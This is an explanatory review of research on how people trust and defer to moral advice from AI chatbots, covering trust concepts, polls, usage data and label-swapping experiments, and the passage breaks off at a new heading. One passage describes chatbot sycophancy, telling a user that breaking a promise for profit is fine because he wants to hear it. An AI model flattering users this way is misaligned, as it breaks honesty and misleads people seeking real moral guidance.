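# How people defer to moral advice from AI: trust, persuasion and differences between countries

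## What does it mean to take moral advice from an AI, and who does it?

An AI moral adviser is any AI system that tells a person what would be right to do. The best-known examples are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text to produce text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Psychologists often use the term "artificial moral advisors", sometimes in a narrower sense. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), for example, describes them as autonomous systems designed to offer ethical recommendations. The broader sense fits ordinary life better, since people can take a moral question to the same chatbot they use for other tasks. Psychologists measure how much people trust such advice and how much it influences them, while philosophers ask whether anyone should take it.

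A man has promised to sell his uncle a laptop for $200, but then finds a buyer who will pay $300. He asks a chatbot what to do. Psychologists have used this everyday case in an experiment.

The chatbot might answer that he gave his word and should keep it, whatever the other buyer offers. That is deontological advice, which tells a person to keep to duties, rights or rules even when breaking them would do more good. Utilitarian advice tells a person to do what has the best total consequences, even if that means harming someone as a means to the result. Utilitarian advice about the laptop would depend on how much each buyer needs it, how hurt the uncle would be, and how a broken promise would affect the family afterwards. The extra $100 doesn't settle the question, because it only moves from the buyer to the seller. The selfish choice therefore isn't necessarily the utilitarian one, though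 the two are easy to confuse.

The laptop case is an everyday dilemma, a common conflict between self-interest and the interests of others. Many people have made a promise and then received a better offer. Moral psychologists have also often used sacrificial dilemmas, in which one person can be harmed to save several. In the best-known version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a bystander into its path. Utilitarian advice is to push the bystander, and deontological advice is not to. This clear conflict makes the case useful in experiments, but hardly anyone will ever face it.

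### What "I trust it" can mean

If the man says he trusts the chatbot, he could mean any of three things. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological research, distinguishes them by building on a standard model of trust between people.

Someone who says he trusts a chatbot could mean that it seems competent, reliable and well-meaning. This is perceived trustworthiness, and it describes his impression rather than the system. Engineers can make a system safer and more accurate, but they cannot program the impression, and people may doubt a good system or admire a bad one. He could also mean that he is willing to rely on the chatbot when he is unsure. Stated trust is this willingness as people report it to researchers. Or he could mean that he actually uses its advice. Trusting behaviour covers whatever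 people do with advice, such as handing over a decision or moving their own judgement towards the recommendation.

In the standard model, a good impression of an adviser produces willingness to rely on it, and that willingness produces action. The laptop case shows how someone can move towards advice without either. Say the man rates selling to the new buyer at 5 on a scale from 1 (clearly wrong) to 7 (clearly fine). He gives the chatbot 2 out of 7 for competence in moral matters and 2 for good intentions, because he thinks of it as a text generator that doesn't understand what an uncle is. He also answers 2 when asked whether he would rely on it for a hard moral choice. Then he reads its reply, which advises him to keep the promise, and he re-rates the sale at 3. He has moved two points towards the advice, even though his stated trust in the chatbot and his rating of its trustworthiness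 are both low.

One man's shift proves little, because he might have got to 3 by himself after another minute of thinking about his uncle. Experimenters therefore compare groups who receive advice with groups who receive none, and people who believe an AI wrote the advice with people who believe a human did. The source label is what experimenters tell participants about the author. It need not be true, so the same paragraph can carry either label. If people rate it lower when it carries the AI label, a plausible explanation is algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer a human to an algorithm that performs as well or better. That definition is hard to apply to moral advice, because there is no agreed way to score advice about promises as there is for a weather forecast.

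Researchers have long known that some people say they trust a system but don't use it, perhaps because the technology makes them anxious or the stakes are high. Everett and colleagues point to the much less studied reverse pattern, in which people call AI untrustworthy but still update their moral judgements on its advice. One cross-cultural experiment they cite found that participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but shifted their judgements towards the advice of both to a similar degree.

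Some of the confusion in this literature comes from the measures. Questionnaires blur perceived trustworthiness and stated trust, because a single scale may include questions about both whether a person trusts ChatGPT and whether they think it is reliable. Some researchers classify movement towards advice as trust and others as persuasion, so two papers can report the same result and seem to be about different subjects. Researchers can also borrow the trust game from economics, in which a player sends money to a partner who decides how much to send back. Everett and colleagues note that the game is much less meaningful with an AI as the partner, since an AI is unlikely to value money as a person does.

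They also distinguish two grounds for a good impression. Performance trust rests on whether the system does its job accurately, and moral trust on whether it seems ethical and sincere. A satnav needs little moral trust. Both kinds seem relevant to a moral adviser, and a person can have one without the other. For example, the man might think the chatbot very good at setting out arguments about promises and still suspect it of flattering him.

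Some philosophers think it is a mistake to talk of trusting an AI. On their view, we can trust only someone who can act from goodwill or answer to commitments, so a person can only rely on an AI, as they would on a chair. Everett and colleagues reply that even if this is right, people may still *treat* AI as something to trust, and they cite evidence that people do. In one study, participants found "I trust the AI" natural to say, but not "I trust the moon".

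### Deferring and weighing reasons

A person who moves towards advice has not necessarily deferred to it. Deference means changing one's view because the adviser said so, and not because one has weighed the reasons. The chatbot might point out that the uncle may have passed up another laptop because he was counting on this one. If the man had not thought of that and now finds it decisive, he has learned something about his situation that he could have learned equally well from anyone else. He has deferred if he skips the explanation, sees that the verdict is to keep the promise and changes his answer to match.

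Most real cases are probably somewhere in the middle. He may use the "good enough" heuristic, accepting the recommendation after a glance at the explanation turns up nothing obviously wrong. Everett and colleagues mention work in which AI moral advice persuaded people without good reasons attached, as if they were checking it this lightly. Or he may have been torn, and let the chatbot's verdict tip the balance as one consideration among several. He may also defer on only part of the question, taking the chatbot's word on whether a spoken promise to sell legally binds him and then working out for himself what he owes his uncle.

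Experimenters can roughly estimate how much people defer by varying the reasons given with the advice. If they remove the reasons, people who were weighing them should change their judgments less. If they give bad reasons, people who defer completely should change their judgments as much as before. Neither test measures people's reasoning directly, and someone given only a verdict may think of reasons for it himself.

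Unlike a stern relative, a chatbot may be sycophantic, meaning that it tends to tell users what they want to hear. If the man's question shows that he wants the $300, a sycophantic chatbot will tell him that selling to the new buyer is fine. He then appears to defer to the chatbot, but he is closer to using it to give himself permission.

Many philosophers would say that deferring matters even if he ends up treating his uncle decently, because it leaves him without moral understanding, a grasp of why an act is right or wrong that is good enough to judge new cases with. Without it, he may be no better at judging what to do about his next promise, even though he has kept this one.

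### How many people ask

Pollsters have asked about personal advice far more often than about moral advice, and the two only partly overlap. The laptop question is both personal and moral. Whether to see a doctor about a mole is personal but has little to do with morality, and someone can ask whether eating meat is wrong without asking about their own life.

The newest British figures come from an Opinium poll of 2,000 adults, published in October 2026 by the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank. According to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*, 21% use AI chatbots for personal guidance, and 42% of Generation Z adults consult AI on personal or relationship matters. Of the people who use AI this way, 54% found it more helpful than family and friends, and 30% found it equally helpful.

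Other British polls give different numbers. In August 2026, the price-comparison service Uswitch found that 43% of UK adults had asked a chatbot for advice on something personal (Advanced Television, *Research*, 2026). Part of the gap surely comes from wording. Uswitch counted anyone who had ever asked, and the usual topics were health, money and career, while the think tank's figure is for people who use chatbots for guidance and leans towards relationships. Ipsos' *Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice* has an earlier figure of 18% for people who had used AI for advice on personal problems or issues. It would be a mistake to treat these figures as a trend, and none of the three counts moral questions as such.

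The Uswitch survey is commercial and deserves some caution, but it asked about behaviour as well as trust. It found that 18% of UK adults said they had acted on a chatbot's personal advice without a second opinion. Of those who had asked for such advice, 48% trusted it at least as much as a friend's or relative's. In experiments, however, people report less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones. One likely reason for the difference is that the 48% figure covers only people who chose to ask a chatbot, while experiments also give advice to people who would never have asked.

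Records of what people type don't depend on memory or on candour with a pollster. The best-known study of such records is OpenAI's from 2025, which drew 1.58 million messages at random from more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classes 49% of messages as "Asking", 40% as "Doing" (drafting, planning, programming) and 11% as "Expressing", and concludes that people value ChatGPT most as an advisor. That advice may be purely practical, such as how to descale a kettle. Relationships and personal reflection, the category nearest to personal advice, accounts for only 1.9% of messages, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. OpenAI's researchers called this use "fairly small", according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*, but at 2.5 billion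 messages a day it comes to nearly 48 million daily messages.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the company's data to September 2026. It covers accounts that individuals manage, excludes business accounts, and keeps the division into asking, doing and expressing. The laptop question would count as asking, as would any request for a fact.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, came closer to the moral question by defining its category more narrowly. Its study *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. An automated classifier found that in about 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives, for instance with a question beginning "Should I…?" An earlier Anthropic study classed 2.9% of conversations as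 "affective", meaning that people brought emotional and personal needs to Claude. The two studies measured different things, and neither percentage is the overall rate at which people confide in Claude.

Anthropic's researchers sorted the 38,000 conversations into nine domains, including ethics. The four largest were health and wellness (27%), career (26%), relationships (12%) and personal finance (11%). Ethics was not among them, so it accounts for at most 11% of guidance conversations, or about one in 150 of all conversations in the filtered sample. That ceiling covers only conversations mainly about ethics, because the classifier put each conversation in a single domain based on its most prominent topic. It could well have filed the man with the laptop under finance, or under relationships because of the uncle. The researchers also left out general requests for opinions, so someone who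 asked whether it is ever right to break a promise would not appear at all. Moral questions are probably scattered through the whole set, and the categories don't show how many there are.

### Religious users

Two research projects did ask people about moral advice in so many words, and both of them concern religion.

Leaders of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints have been warning members about AI since at least 2024. Gerrit W. Gong, one of its apostles, told an audience in 2025 that AI cannot provide "independent moral guidance". Matthew Miles of Brigham Young University–Idaho, Peter Cardon of the University of Southern California and a third author surveyed 1,797 self-identified members across the United States to learn whether they were heeding the warnings. Miles and Cardon discuss the research in The Salt Lake Tribune's *‘Mormon Land’: Should you confess your sins to A.I.?*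 (2026). The share who thought it "appropriate" to use AI to "receive advice on personal ethical dilemmas" rose from about a quarter in 2025 to 42% in 2026, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *LDS leaders have warned against treating A.I. like God. Are members listening?* (2026). The share willing to discuss their "personal worthiness" with a chatbot rose from 17% to 29%.

The question does concern morality, but it asks what is appropriate, not what anyone has done. The size of the rise is also uncertain, because people were recruited differently in the two years. A polling firm ran one wave in autumn 2025 and another in autumn 2026, but in 2025 students at the university added a snowball survey, in which respondents recruit further respondents. This could have inflated the increase or hidden some of it, though a rise of about 17 points in a year is hard to explain by sampling alone. Members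 who had most fully integrated AI into their faith were also the most likely to call themselves "very active" in the church. Nearly 60% of them did, compared with 40% of those who avoided AI altogether.

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, by Zheng, Law and colleagues, reports a similar pattern among Americans in general. Its two preregistered studies, run in 2025, recruited 348 and 347 people online, balanced for sex, age, ethnicity and politics. A little under 60% were Christian, and many of the rest were agnostics or atheists. The main question was "How often do you seek moral advice from an AI chatbot?", with answers from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). People who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33, so religious practice accounts for about a tenth of the variation in asking. The link remained when the researchers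 controlled for age, education, income, social status and political views.

Zheng and colleagues tested several possible explanations for the link with religion together, and two helped explain it in both studies. The larger factor was a general habit of seeking advice. Religious people more often sought moral advice from 13 other sources, all of them secular and human, and this habit accounted for roughly 70% of the link in one study and 45% in the other. They seem to use AI in addition to their other advisers, not in place of them. The smaller factor was a belief that chatbots are "trusted authorities" on moral matters, which accounted for a little over a fifth of the link in each study. Belief in objective moral truth, which might have made it seem unimportant who gives the advice, explained almost nothing.

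The finding about authority is the weaker of the two. In the later study, the association between religious practice and seeing chatbots as moral authorities fell by more than half once the researchers controlled for demographics, and it was no longer statistically significant. Their estimate of how much this view of chatbots explains the link between religious practice and asking AI for moral advice uses the association without those controls. The finding about the habit of consultation has a problem too. People answered the questions about AI and the other 13 sources on the same seven-point scale in the same survey, and some people tend to choose higher numbers on any question. All the data come from single points in time, so they cannot show that religious practice causes people to ask AI for moral advice.

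*God or the Machine* (2026) seems to point the opposite way. It reports on a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans and on 411 religious Americans, and links stronger religiosity to more negative attitudes towards AI. However, its questions were about anxiety and threat, while Zheng and colleagues asked how often people seek advice. A devout person may dread what AI will do to the world and still ask it for advice. Zheng and colleagues say explicitly that they make no claim about whether people follow the advice they get.

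## Do people trust moral advice less when it comes from an AI?

In experiments, people trust a moral adviser a little less when they know it is an AI. When they don't know who wrote the advice, they often like an AI's advice as much as a human's, or more.

### Machines that seem to lack a mind

Research on algorithm aversion began with statistical models rather than moral advice. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reviews findings from this research that people lose confidence in a model faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake, and that they give more weight to advice from a human expert than to the same advice from a model.

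Bigman and Gray found a similar reluctance in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018). Their participants did not want machines making decisions with moral consequences in areas such as transport, parole and healthcare. The paper traces this to a belief that machines lack a mind, and especially inner experience. On this view, something that has never suffered can't properly weigh anyone else's suffering, even if it calculates well.

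That research applies imperfectly to chatbots. A machine that grants parole takes a decision away from people, while a chatbot that gives advice leaves the decision to the person who asked. Someone could object to machines making such decisions and still be interested in a chatbot's advice. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, also point out that earlier experiments either described a hypothetical algorithm or offered recommendations without intelligible reasons. An LLM gives its reasons in ordinary language, so readers can examine them before deciding what to do.

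People who distrust an AI adviser sometimes explain that it has no mind. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decision-making in the military, compared a robot adviser with a human one. Participants felt the same conflict between saving more lives and keeping to moral principles with either adviser, but those advised by the robot often doubted that it understood morality. One wrote, "He is a computer program and does not know moral correctness." Some gave the robot no credit for its moral reasoning even when its advice matched their own view, and nobody reported following it blindly. These comments show how people justify their distrust, but the reasons they give may not be what caused it.

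### The same advice under two labels

Myers and Everett ran four preregistered studies with 2,604 people in the United Kingdom, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. In the first two studies, 2,038 of them read identical advice labeled as coming from either a human or an AI.

In Study 1, some participants learned that human experts can use their extensive training to give moral advice. The others learned that artificial moral advisers can use the latest advances in machine learning to do so. Everyone then read a sacrificial dilemma and gave their own answer before seeing the adviser's. In one dilemma, people are hiding in a cellar from enemy soldiers, who will find them unless someone smothers a crying baby. A utilitarian adviser recommended smothering the baby because killing one person would have better consequences overall. A deontological adviser said that killing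 people is just wrong, even when it has good consequences.

Participants rated the adviser's trustworthiness from 1 to 7. They also rated how willing they would be to trust the adviser on other issues, and how much they would blame someone who followed the advice. They then repeated the ratings for a second adviser, who gave the opposite kind of advice on a different dilemma. Each participant saw either two human advisers or two AI advisers.

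The AI did worse than the human adviser on all three measures. Participants rated the human as more trustworthy, by 0.12 in Study 1 and 0.29 in Study 2, which had 1,030 new participants. These are standardised coefficients, so 0.29 means a gap of roughly three-tenths of a standard deviation, a measure of how much ratings vary. If the standard deviation is about 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, the gap is less than half a point. Participants were also more willing to trust the human on other issues, by 0.25 in Study 1 and 0.29 in Study 2. They would blame someone somewhat more for following the AI, by 0.22 in Study 1 and 0.11 in Study 2.

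The penalty in Study 1 was probably larger than 0.12, because it varied with the dilemma. When Myers and Everett accounted for whether participants agreed with the advice, the penalty was 0.14 in dilemmas like the crying baby, where killing one person is the means of saving the others. It was 0.32 in dilemmas where the death is a side effect, such as redirecting poisonous gas from a room with several people to a room with one.

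Participants still thought the AI reasonably trustworthy, though somewhat less so than the human. Its average trust ratings tended to fall above the middle of the scale.

### Does a utilitarian AI fare worst?

Giving utilitarian advice can reduce trust in an adviser more than being labelled an AI does. In Study 2, Myers and Everett used dilemmas about killing and about helping. In one helping dilemma, an engineer had planned to spend a week volunteering to build houses, but her mother was stuck at home after an operation and feeling lonely. The utilitarian adviser recommended building the houses because that would bring more happiness to more people. The other adviser said that we have special duties to those close to us. Across both kinds of dilemma, advisers who rejected the utilitarian option were trusted more, with a difference of 0.42.

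Much of that advantage came from agreement. About two-thirds of participants preferred the non-utilitarian option in the helping dilemmas, and people tend to trust an adviser who shares their view. After Myers and Everett controlled for agreement, the penalty for utilitarian advice about helping disappeared, and the penalty for recommending that someone be killed fell to 0.11. In Study 1, participants trusted utilitarian advisers less when killing was the means of saving the others but more when it was a side effect, which matched their own judgements. With agreement controlled, a small penalty of 0.09 remained in both kinds of case.

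Myers and Everett found that the trust penalties for being an AI and for giving utilitarian advice roughly add up. Neither of their studies found a statistically significant interaction between the two in the main analysis of trust, so there was no clear sign that utilitarian advice reduces trust in AIs more than in humans, even though it fits the stereotype of AI as a cold calculator. When they controlled for agreement in Study 2's killing dilemmas, humans lost more trust than AIs by recommending the killing. That interaction had a p-value of 0.019 and was one of many tests, so it is only tentative evidence. An earlier study they cite, of a self-driving car in a similar dilemma, also found that people trusted humans more than AI, and found no interaction with the decision.

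A possible reason is that people expect utilitarian advice from an AI and so judge it less harshly than a human for giving it. Participants in Study 2 were more surprised when an AI gave non-utilitarian advice than when a human did. Myers and Everett suggest that an AI could therefore be useful for raising harsh options that deserve consideration. A human adviser may keep quiet about such options to avoid looking callous, whereas an AI could mention them with less social disapproval.

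Studies 3a and 3b tested these expectations more directly by leaving out the labels. In Study 3a, 189 participants saw three anonymous advisers' responses to three versions of the crying-baby dilemma. One adviser always opposed the killing. Another changed to supporting it when the number of people in hiding rose from five to a hundred. The third changed only when the baby would be smothered with a pillow instead of a hand, which is hard to defend as a moral reason. Participants trusted the adviser who always opposed the killing most and thought the one swayed by the pillow was the most likely to be an AI.

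This suggested that people expect AI to be erratic, but Study 3a had not included a consistent utilitarian. Study 3b did, with 377 participants and a new dilemma in which a man must kill a colleague to stop a bomb. The consistent utilitarian was picked by 48.5% as the adviser most likely to be an AI. The adviser who always refused to kill was most often picked as the human (38.2%) and was again the most trusted. Participants trusted this adviser more than the one who changed position when a thousand lives were at stake, although they agreed with the two about equally.

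Myers and Everett conclude that people may be averse to machines making moral decisions partly because they expect machines to be reliably utilitarian. This can't be the whole explanation, because an AI that advised against killing anyone would then have avoided most of the loss of trust, and it did not. The interaction in Study 2 even suggests that the gap in trust between human and AI advisors was wider when their advice about killing was non-utilitarian.

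People may distrust an AI's moral advice even after agreeing with it once. Myers and Everett asked participants whether they expected the adviser to share their view on a different moral problem. People who agreed with a human took this as a sign that they would agree again, but people who agreed with an AI expected more disagreement in future. The effect was small (0.10 in Study 1 and 0.19 in Study 2), but it appeared in both studies. A developer therefore could not remove the distrust just by making an AI match each user's opinions.

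The evidence from these studies is narrow because each rating of trust came from a single question, and the advisers gave a sentence of principle where a chatbot would give several paragraphs. Myers and Everett also deliberately avoided the look of ChatGPT and used mostly extreme dilemmas. The lower trust in AI does seem to extend to everyday dilemmas, where Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, also found that people rated human advisers as more trustworthy. The cross-cultural experiment described earlier shows that this lower trust isn't limited to Britain.

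### When nobody knows who wrote it

Another group of experiments seems to contradict these findings. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 286 American adults to compare ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong. Some acts were serious, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and others merely broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. An undergraduate had written one passage in each pair, and GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had written the other. The researchers used the best answers from 68 students but took GPT-4's first answer every time. They did not mention AI, and only seven participants guessed that it was involved.

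Participants rated GPT-4 higher on seven of the ten measures. They agreed more with its responses and judged their author to be more intelligent, rational, fair, virtuous and trustworthy, and a better person. Ratings of how compassionate, emotional or biased the authors were did not differ reliably.

The margin was small, however. On a scale where 0 meant no overall preference and 10 meant preferring GPT-4 in every pair, the median score was 1.4. The effect size that Aharoni and colleagues report is large because most participants shared this slight preference.

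At the end of the survey, the researchers asked participants how willing they would be to consider asking a chatbot for moral advice. The average answer was 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, below the midpoint, even though participants had just rated GPT-4's moral reasoning above a student's. They had also rated its author as trustworthy, but nearly all of them were picturing a person when they did so. About half had assumed that undergraduates wrote the passages.

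The human passages were also a low standard for comparison, since a philosophy student's few sentences on why robbery is wrong aren't expert advice. The two sets of passages may have differed more in polish than in moral insight. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference for GPT-4's passages to style. GPT-4's passages were also somewhat longer, averaging 405 characters against 324 for the human ones.

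*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion and colleagues, 2025) made a harder comparison than earlier work. It compared advice from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to Meincke and colleagues, people who did not know the source rated GPT-4o's advice above both Appiah's and that of a representative sample of humans on qualities such as trustworthiness and correctness. Meincke and colleagues also note a weakness in the study, which is that some of the columns appeared before GPT-4o's training data cutoff, so the model may have already seen Appiah's answers.

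Meincke and colleagues avoided that problem by using 20 dilemmas from columns published after GPT-4's release. They also gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, so that differences in style would be less likely to affect the ratings. Their pilot study had 187 raters: 100 people from an online panel, 69 MBA students, and 18 academics and clergy chosen for their expertise in ethics. None of the raters knew which advice came from GPT-4 and which from Appiah.

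Raters who saw one piece of advice at a time found GPT-4 and the philosopher Appiah about equally useful. Their ratings differed by 0.11 points on a seven-point scale, with a margin of error of more than a third of a point either way. Raters who saw both answers side by side chose GPT-4's in 57% of cases. Members of the online panel chose it 59.6% of the time, the experts 55.5% and the MBA students 51.3%. Only the panel's preference was statistically significant on its own. The experts didn't find GPT-4's advice clearly worse than Appiah's, but only 11 of them compared the two side by side, which is too few to show that it was as good.

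Appiah told the researchers he attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average" through its broad training, according to Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* (2026). An answer close to what most readers already think would do well in a vote on usefulness, whether or not it was good ethical advice.

### Before and after seeing the advice

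In their main experiment, Meincke and colleagues separated whether people had seen the advice from whether they knew who wrote it, which the earlier studies had not done. They randomly divided 642 people into three groups and showed each person five of the Ethicist dilemmas.

One group of participants saw only the dilemmas. They imagined being the reader who had written in and chose between advice from a human expert and advice from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI 27.4% of the time.

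Another group saw both pieces of advice with accurate labels and chose the AI's as more useful 46.8% of the time. The remaining group saw the same advice without labels and chose the AI's 53.7% of the time.

Part of the jump from 27% to 47% may come from a change in the question, as Meincke and colleagues acknowledge. The group that saw no advice said whom they would *prefer to receive advice from*, while the other two groups said which advice was *more useful to the reader*. Someone could think ChatGPT's reply more useful and still want to hear from a person. Meincke and colleagues present the jump as evidence that people become less averse to AI advice once they see how good it is, but their data can't show how much of the jump is due to the wording.

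The effect of seeing the advice also depended on the dilemma. In four of the 20, people preferred the AI less often after reading its advice. These dilemmas tended to carry little emotional weight, such as whether to move beach gear that someone has left unattended. Appiah had given clear instructions in them while GPT-4 had been more abstract, and readers with a small practical problem may mostly want an answer.

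The difference between 46.8% and 53.7% better isolates the effect of the labels, because the advice and the question stayed the same. Knowing the source lowered the AI's result by about seven percentage points. Participants also rated the usefulness of each answer on a seven-point scale. With labels, they rated Appiah's advice 0.28 points higher than GPT-4's. Without labels, they rated GPT-4's advice 0.11 points higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

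"Aversion" may not be the right word for what these ratings show. In Meincke and colleagues' statistical model, revealing the source raised Appiah's ratings by about 0.24 points and lowered GPT-4's by about 0.15, a drop that was not statistically significant by itself. Participants may have rewarded a human expert at least as much as they penalized a machine. The label also identified Appiah as an expert, and an anonymous stranger's ratings might not have risen at all.

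### Guessing the author

Advice often has no label showing whether it came from an AI, for instance when a friend forwards it or a stranger posts it online, so people may guess. *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) studied how such guesses relate to whether people agree. Qian works at Google DeepMind, and the other two authors are at European universities and research institutes.

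The researchers first collected answers to 60 scenarios from people and from two versions of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Each answer was a yes or no with a short written justification. Another 230 people then read about 45 answers each, some by humans and some by AI. They guessed who had written each one, with a small bonus for every correct guess, and recorded whether they agreed with the judgement and with the justification.

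Participants correctly guessed who had written the answers 64% of the time when the answers involved the earlier version of GPT-3.5, and 71% of the time for the later one (chance would be 50%). Whether a human or the AI had actually written an answer had no consistent effect on how much participants agreed with it. They preferred human answers to trivial questions, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. In the most emotionally difficult dilemmas, such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save five, they preferred the AI's answers, though this preference was clear only for the later version.

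Participants' agreement with an answer depended more consistently on who they believed had written it than on who actually had. When Garcia and colleagues pooled the results for the two versions, participants agreed less with answers they thought were AI-written in every type of scenario. The standardised difference was 0.67 for trivial questions, 0.31 for dilemmas at a distance and 0.50 for up-close ones. So the people who preferred the AI's answers on the hardest dilemmas also tended to think that the answers they agreed with came from humans. The pattern was weaker with the later version, where the belief made no significant difference for the hardest dilemmas.

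Garcia and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 shorten the earlier version's answers and add some typing errors. Correct guesses fell below 60% with a new group of raters, who still agreed less with answers they thought an AI had written. The researchers suggest that people treat humans as their own group and AI as outsiders, and that this matters most when moral values are at stake.

Garcia and colleagues did not assign beliefs about the author, so the influence could also run in the opposite direction. A reader who finds a justification callous may conclude that only a machine could have written it. The wording of the answers gives this some support, since words such as "lives", "save" and "deaths" went with disagreement, and in the rewritten set similar cost-benefit words also led people to guess AI. Yet the models were no more utilitarian than the human writers, and the later version was less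 so in the hardest dilemmas. The readers seem to have relied on the same stereotype that Myers and Everett found.

Meincke and colleagues randomly assigned people to see the advice with or without labels, so comparing those groups gives better evidence that knowing the author changes people's opinion of the advice. Garcia and colleagues didn't preregister their experiments, and they collected the data in early 2024 with models that were already old. They add the finding that readers still think about the author when the advice has no label.

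### How the results fit together

The table sets out what the participants in each study knew and what they were judging.

| Study | Did people know the author? | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myers and Everett, Studies 1 and 2 | Yes | Either human or AI advisers, giving identical advice | Less trust in AI, by about 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations |
| Aharoni and colleagues | No | Pairs of passages by GPT-4 and students | GPT-4 better on 7 of 10 measures |
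| Dillion and colleagues | No | Advice from GPT-4o and the Ethicist | GPT-4o better |
| Meincke and colleagues, pilot | No | One piece of advice at a time | No clear difference |
| Meincke and colleagues, pilot | No | Both pieces side by side | AI's chosen 57% of the time |
| Meincke and colleagues, experiment | Yes | Choice of adviser before seeing any advice | AI chosen 27% of the time |
| Meincke and colleagues, experiment | Yes | Both pieces side by side | AI's chosen 47% of the time |
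| Meincke and colleagues, experiment | No | Both pieces side by side | AI's chosen 54% of the time |
| Garcia and colleagues | They guessed | One answer at a time | Less agreement with answers they thought were AI-written |

Most of the conflict between these results is explained by whether people knew who wrote the advice. The AI did at least as well as the human in every comparison where people didn't know, and worse in every comparison where they did. These results are compatible because a blind rating measures how good readers think a text is, which is only weak evidence of how much they trust AI.

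Trust also depends on whether people have seen the advice. People choosing an adviser in advance have only a general impression to go on, and the general impression of AI as a moral adviser is poor. People who have read the advice can also judge its quality. Myers and Everett's participants saw the advice before rating the adviser, but it was a single sentence and identical for both labels, so the AI couldn't gain trust through better advice. Meincke and colleagues' participants read full replies and slightly preferred the AI's when they didn't know the source, which partly offset the negative effect of the AI label.

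Comparing two answers side by side makes small differences easier to see. This is probably why GPT-4 and Appiah received similar ratings when raters saw one answer at a time, while a modest majority preferred GPT-4 in direct comparisons. Side-by-side comparison might also draw attention to the labels, since "AI" stands out more next to "human". However, the penalty for AI advice doesn't depend on this contrast, because Myers and Everett found it among people who saw only one kind of adviser.

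The two experiments that assigned labels at random found penalties of roughly the same size. In Meincke and colleagues' ratings of usefulness, the labels shifted the gap between Appiah and GPT-4 by 0.25 standard deviations in Appiah's favour. In Myers and Everett's Study 2, the penalty for trustworthiness was 0.29, even though the dilemmas, the advice and the questions were all different. A quarter of a standard deviation seems a reasonable estimate of how much the AI label lowers ratings when the alternative is a human expert.

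Most people with a moral problem would turn to a friend or relative, or worry about it alone, rather than consult an expert. None of these experiments compared AI with those alternatives, and a person who prefers Appiah's advice to ChatGPT's might well prefer ChatGPT's to a friend's or relative's. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also well out of date now, and newer models may write advice that readers like better. It's less clear that better advice would shrink the penalty for coming from an AI, which Myers and Everett found even when the wording was identical.

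## Does AI moral advice change what people judge to be right?

Moral advice from an AI changes people's judgements. When two groups read opposite advice about the same everyday dilemma, their answers usually differ by 10 to 20 points on a 100-point scale, and the gap can be much larger in the trolley problem. Telling readers that a human wrote the advice barely changes the gap.

In the experiments behind these figures, researchers randomly vary both what the advice recommends and whether it is labeled as coming from an AI or a human. An AI wrote the advice under both labels, so the experiments compare how people respond to the labels, not how they respond to AI and human writing.

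### The trolley problem

The first test with ChatGPT was *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023). In December 2022, within a month of the chatbot's release, the researchers asked it whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. They used several wordings and opened a new conversation each time. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and the researchers kept three answers of each kind.

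A week later, the researchers showed each participant one of the six answers and one of two versions of the trolley problem. The "bridge" version is about pushing a stranger, while in the "switch" version someone can divert the trolley to a track where it will kill one person instead of five. They told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT, "an AI-powered chatbot, which uses deep learning to talk like a human". For the others, they removed every mention of ChatGPT and credited the answer to a "moral advisor".

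Most people think it wrong to push the stranger, but the advice could reverse that majority. In the team's follow-up paper, *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), 72% of people who thought the advice came from a moral advisor approved of pushing after reading advice in favour, compared with 17% after reading advice against. When the advice was labelled as ChatGPT's, the figures were 63% and 25%.

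The advice had a smaller but still clear influence in the switch version. The shift was about 3.7 times its standard error (the amount by which an estimate typically varies by chance) under either label, and researchers usually consider anything above 2 significant.

Krügel and colleagues conclude that the advice had almost the same effect whether or not people knew it came from ChatGPT. That fits the switch version well. In the bridge version, however, opposite advice put people 55 percentage points apart under the human label and 38 points apart under the ChatGPT label. The p-value for this difference was 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The follow-up experiment, with 1,269 people in the analysis, showed the same pattern, with 75% against 18% under the human label and 70% against 27% under the ChatGPT label. The team again describes the two as equally influential, although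 participants rated ChatGPT as less authoritative. In this dilemma, though, the ChatGPT label seems to have reduced the advice's effect by perhaps a quarter to a third.

### Leaving out 59% of the participants

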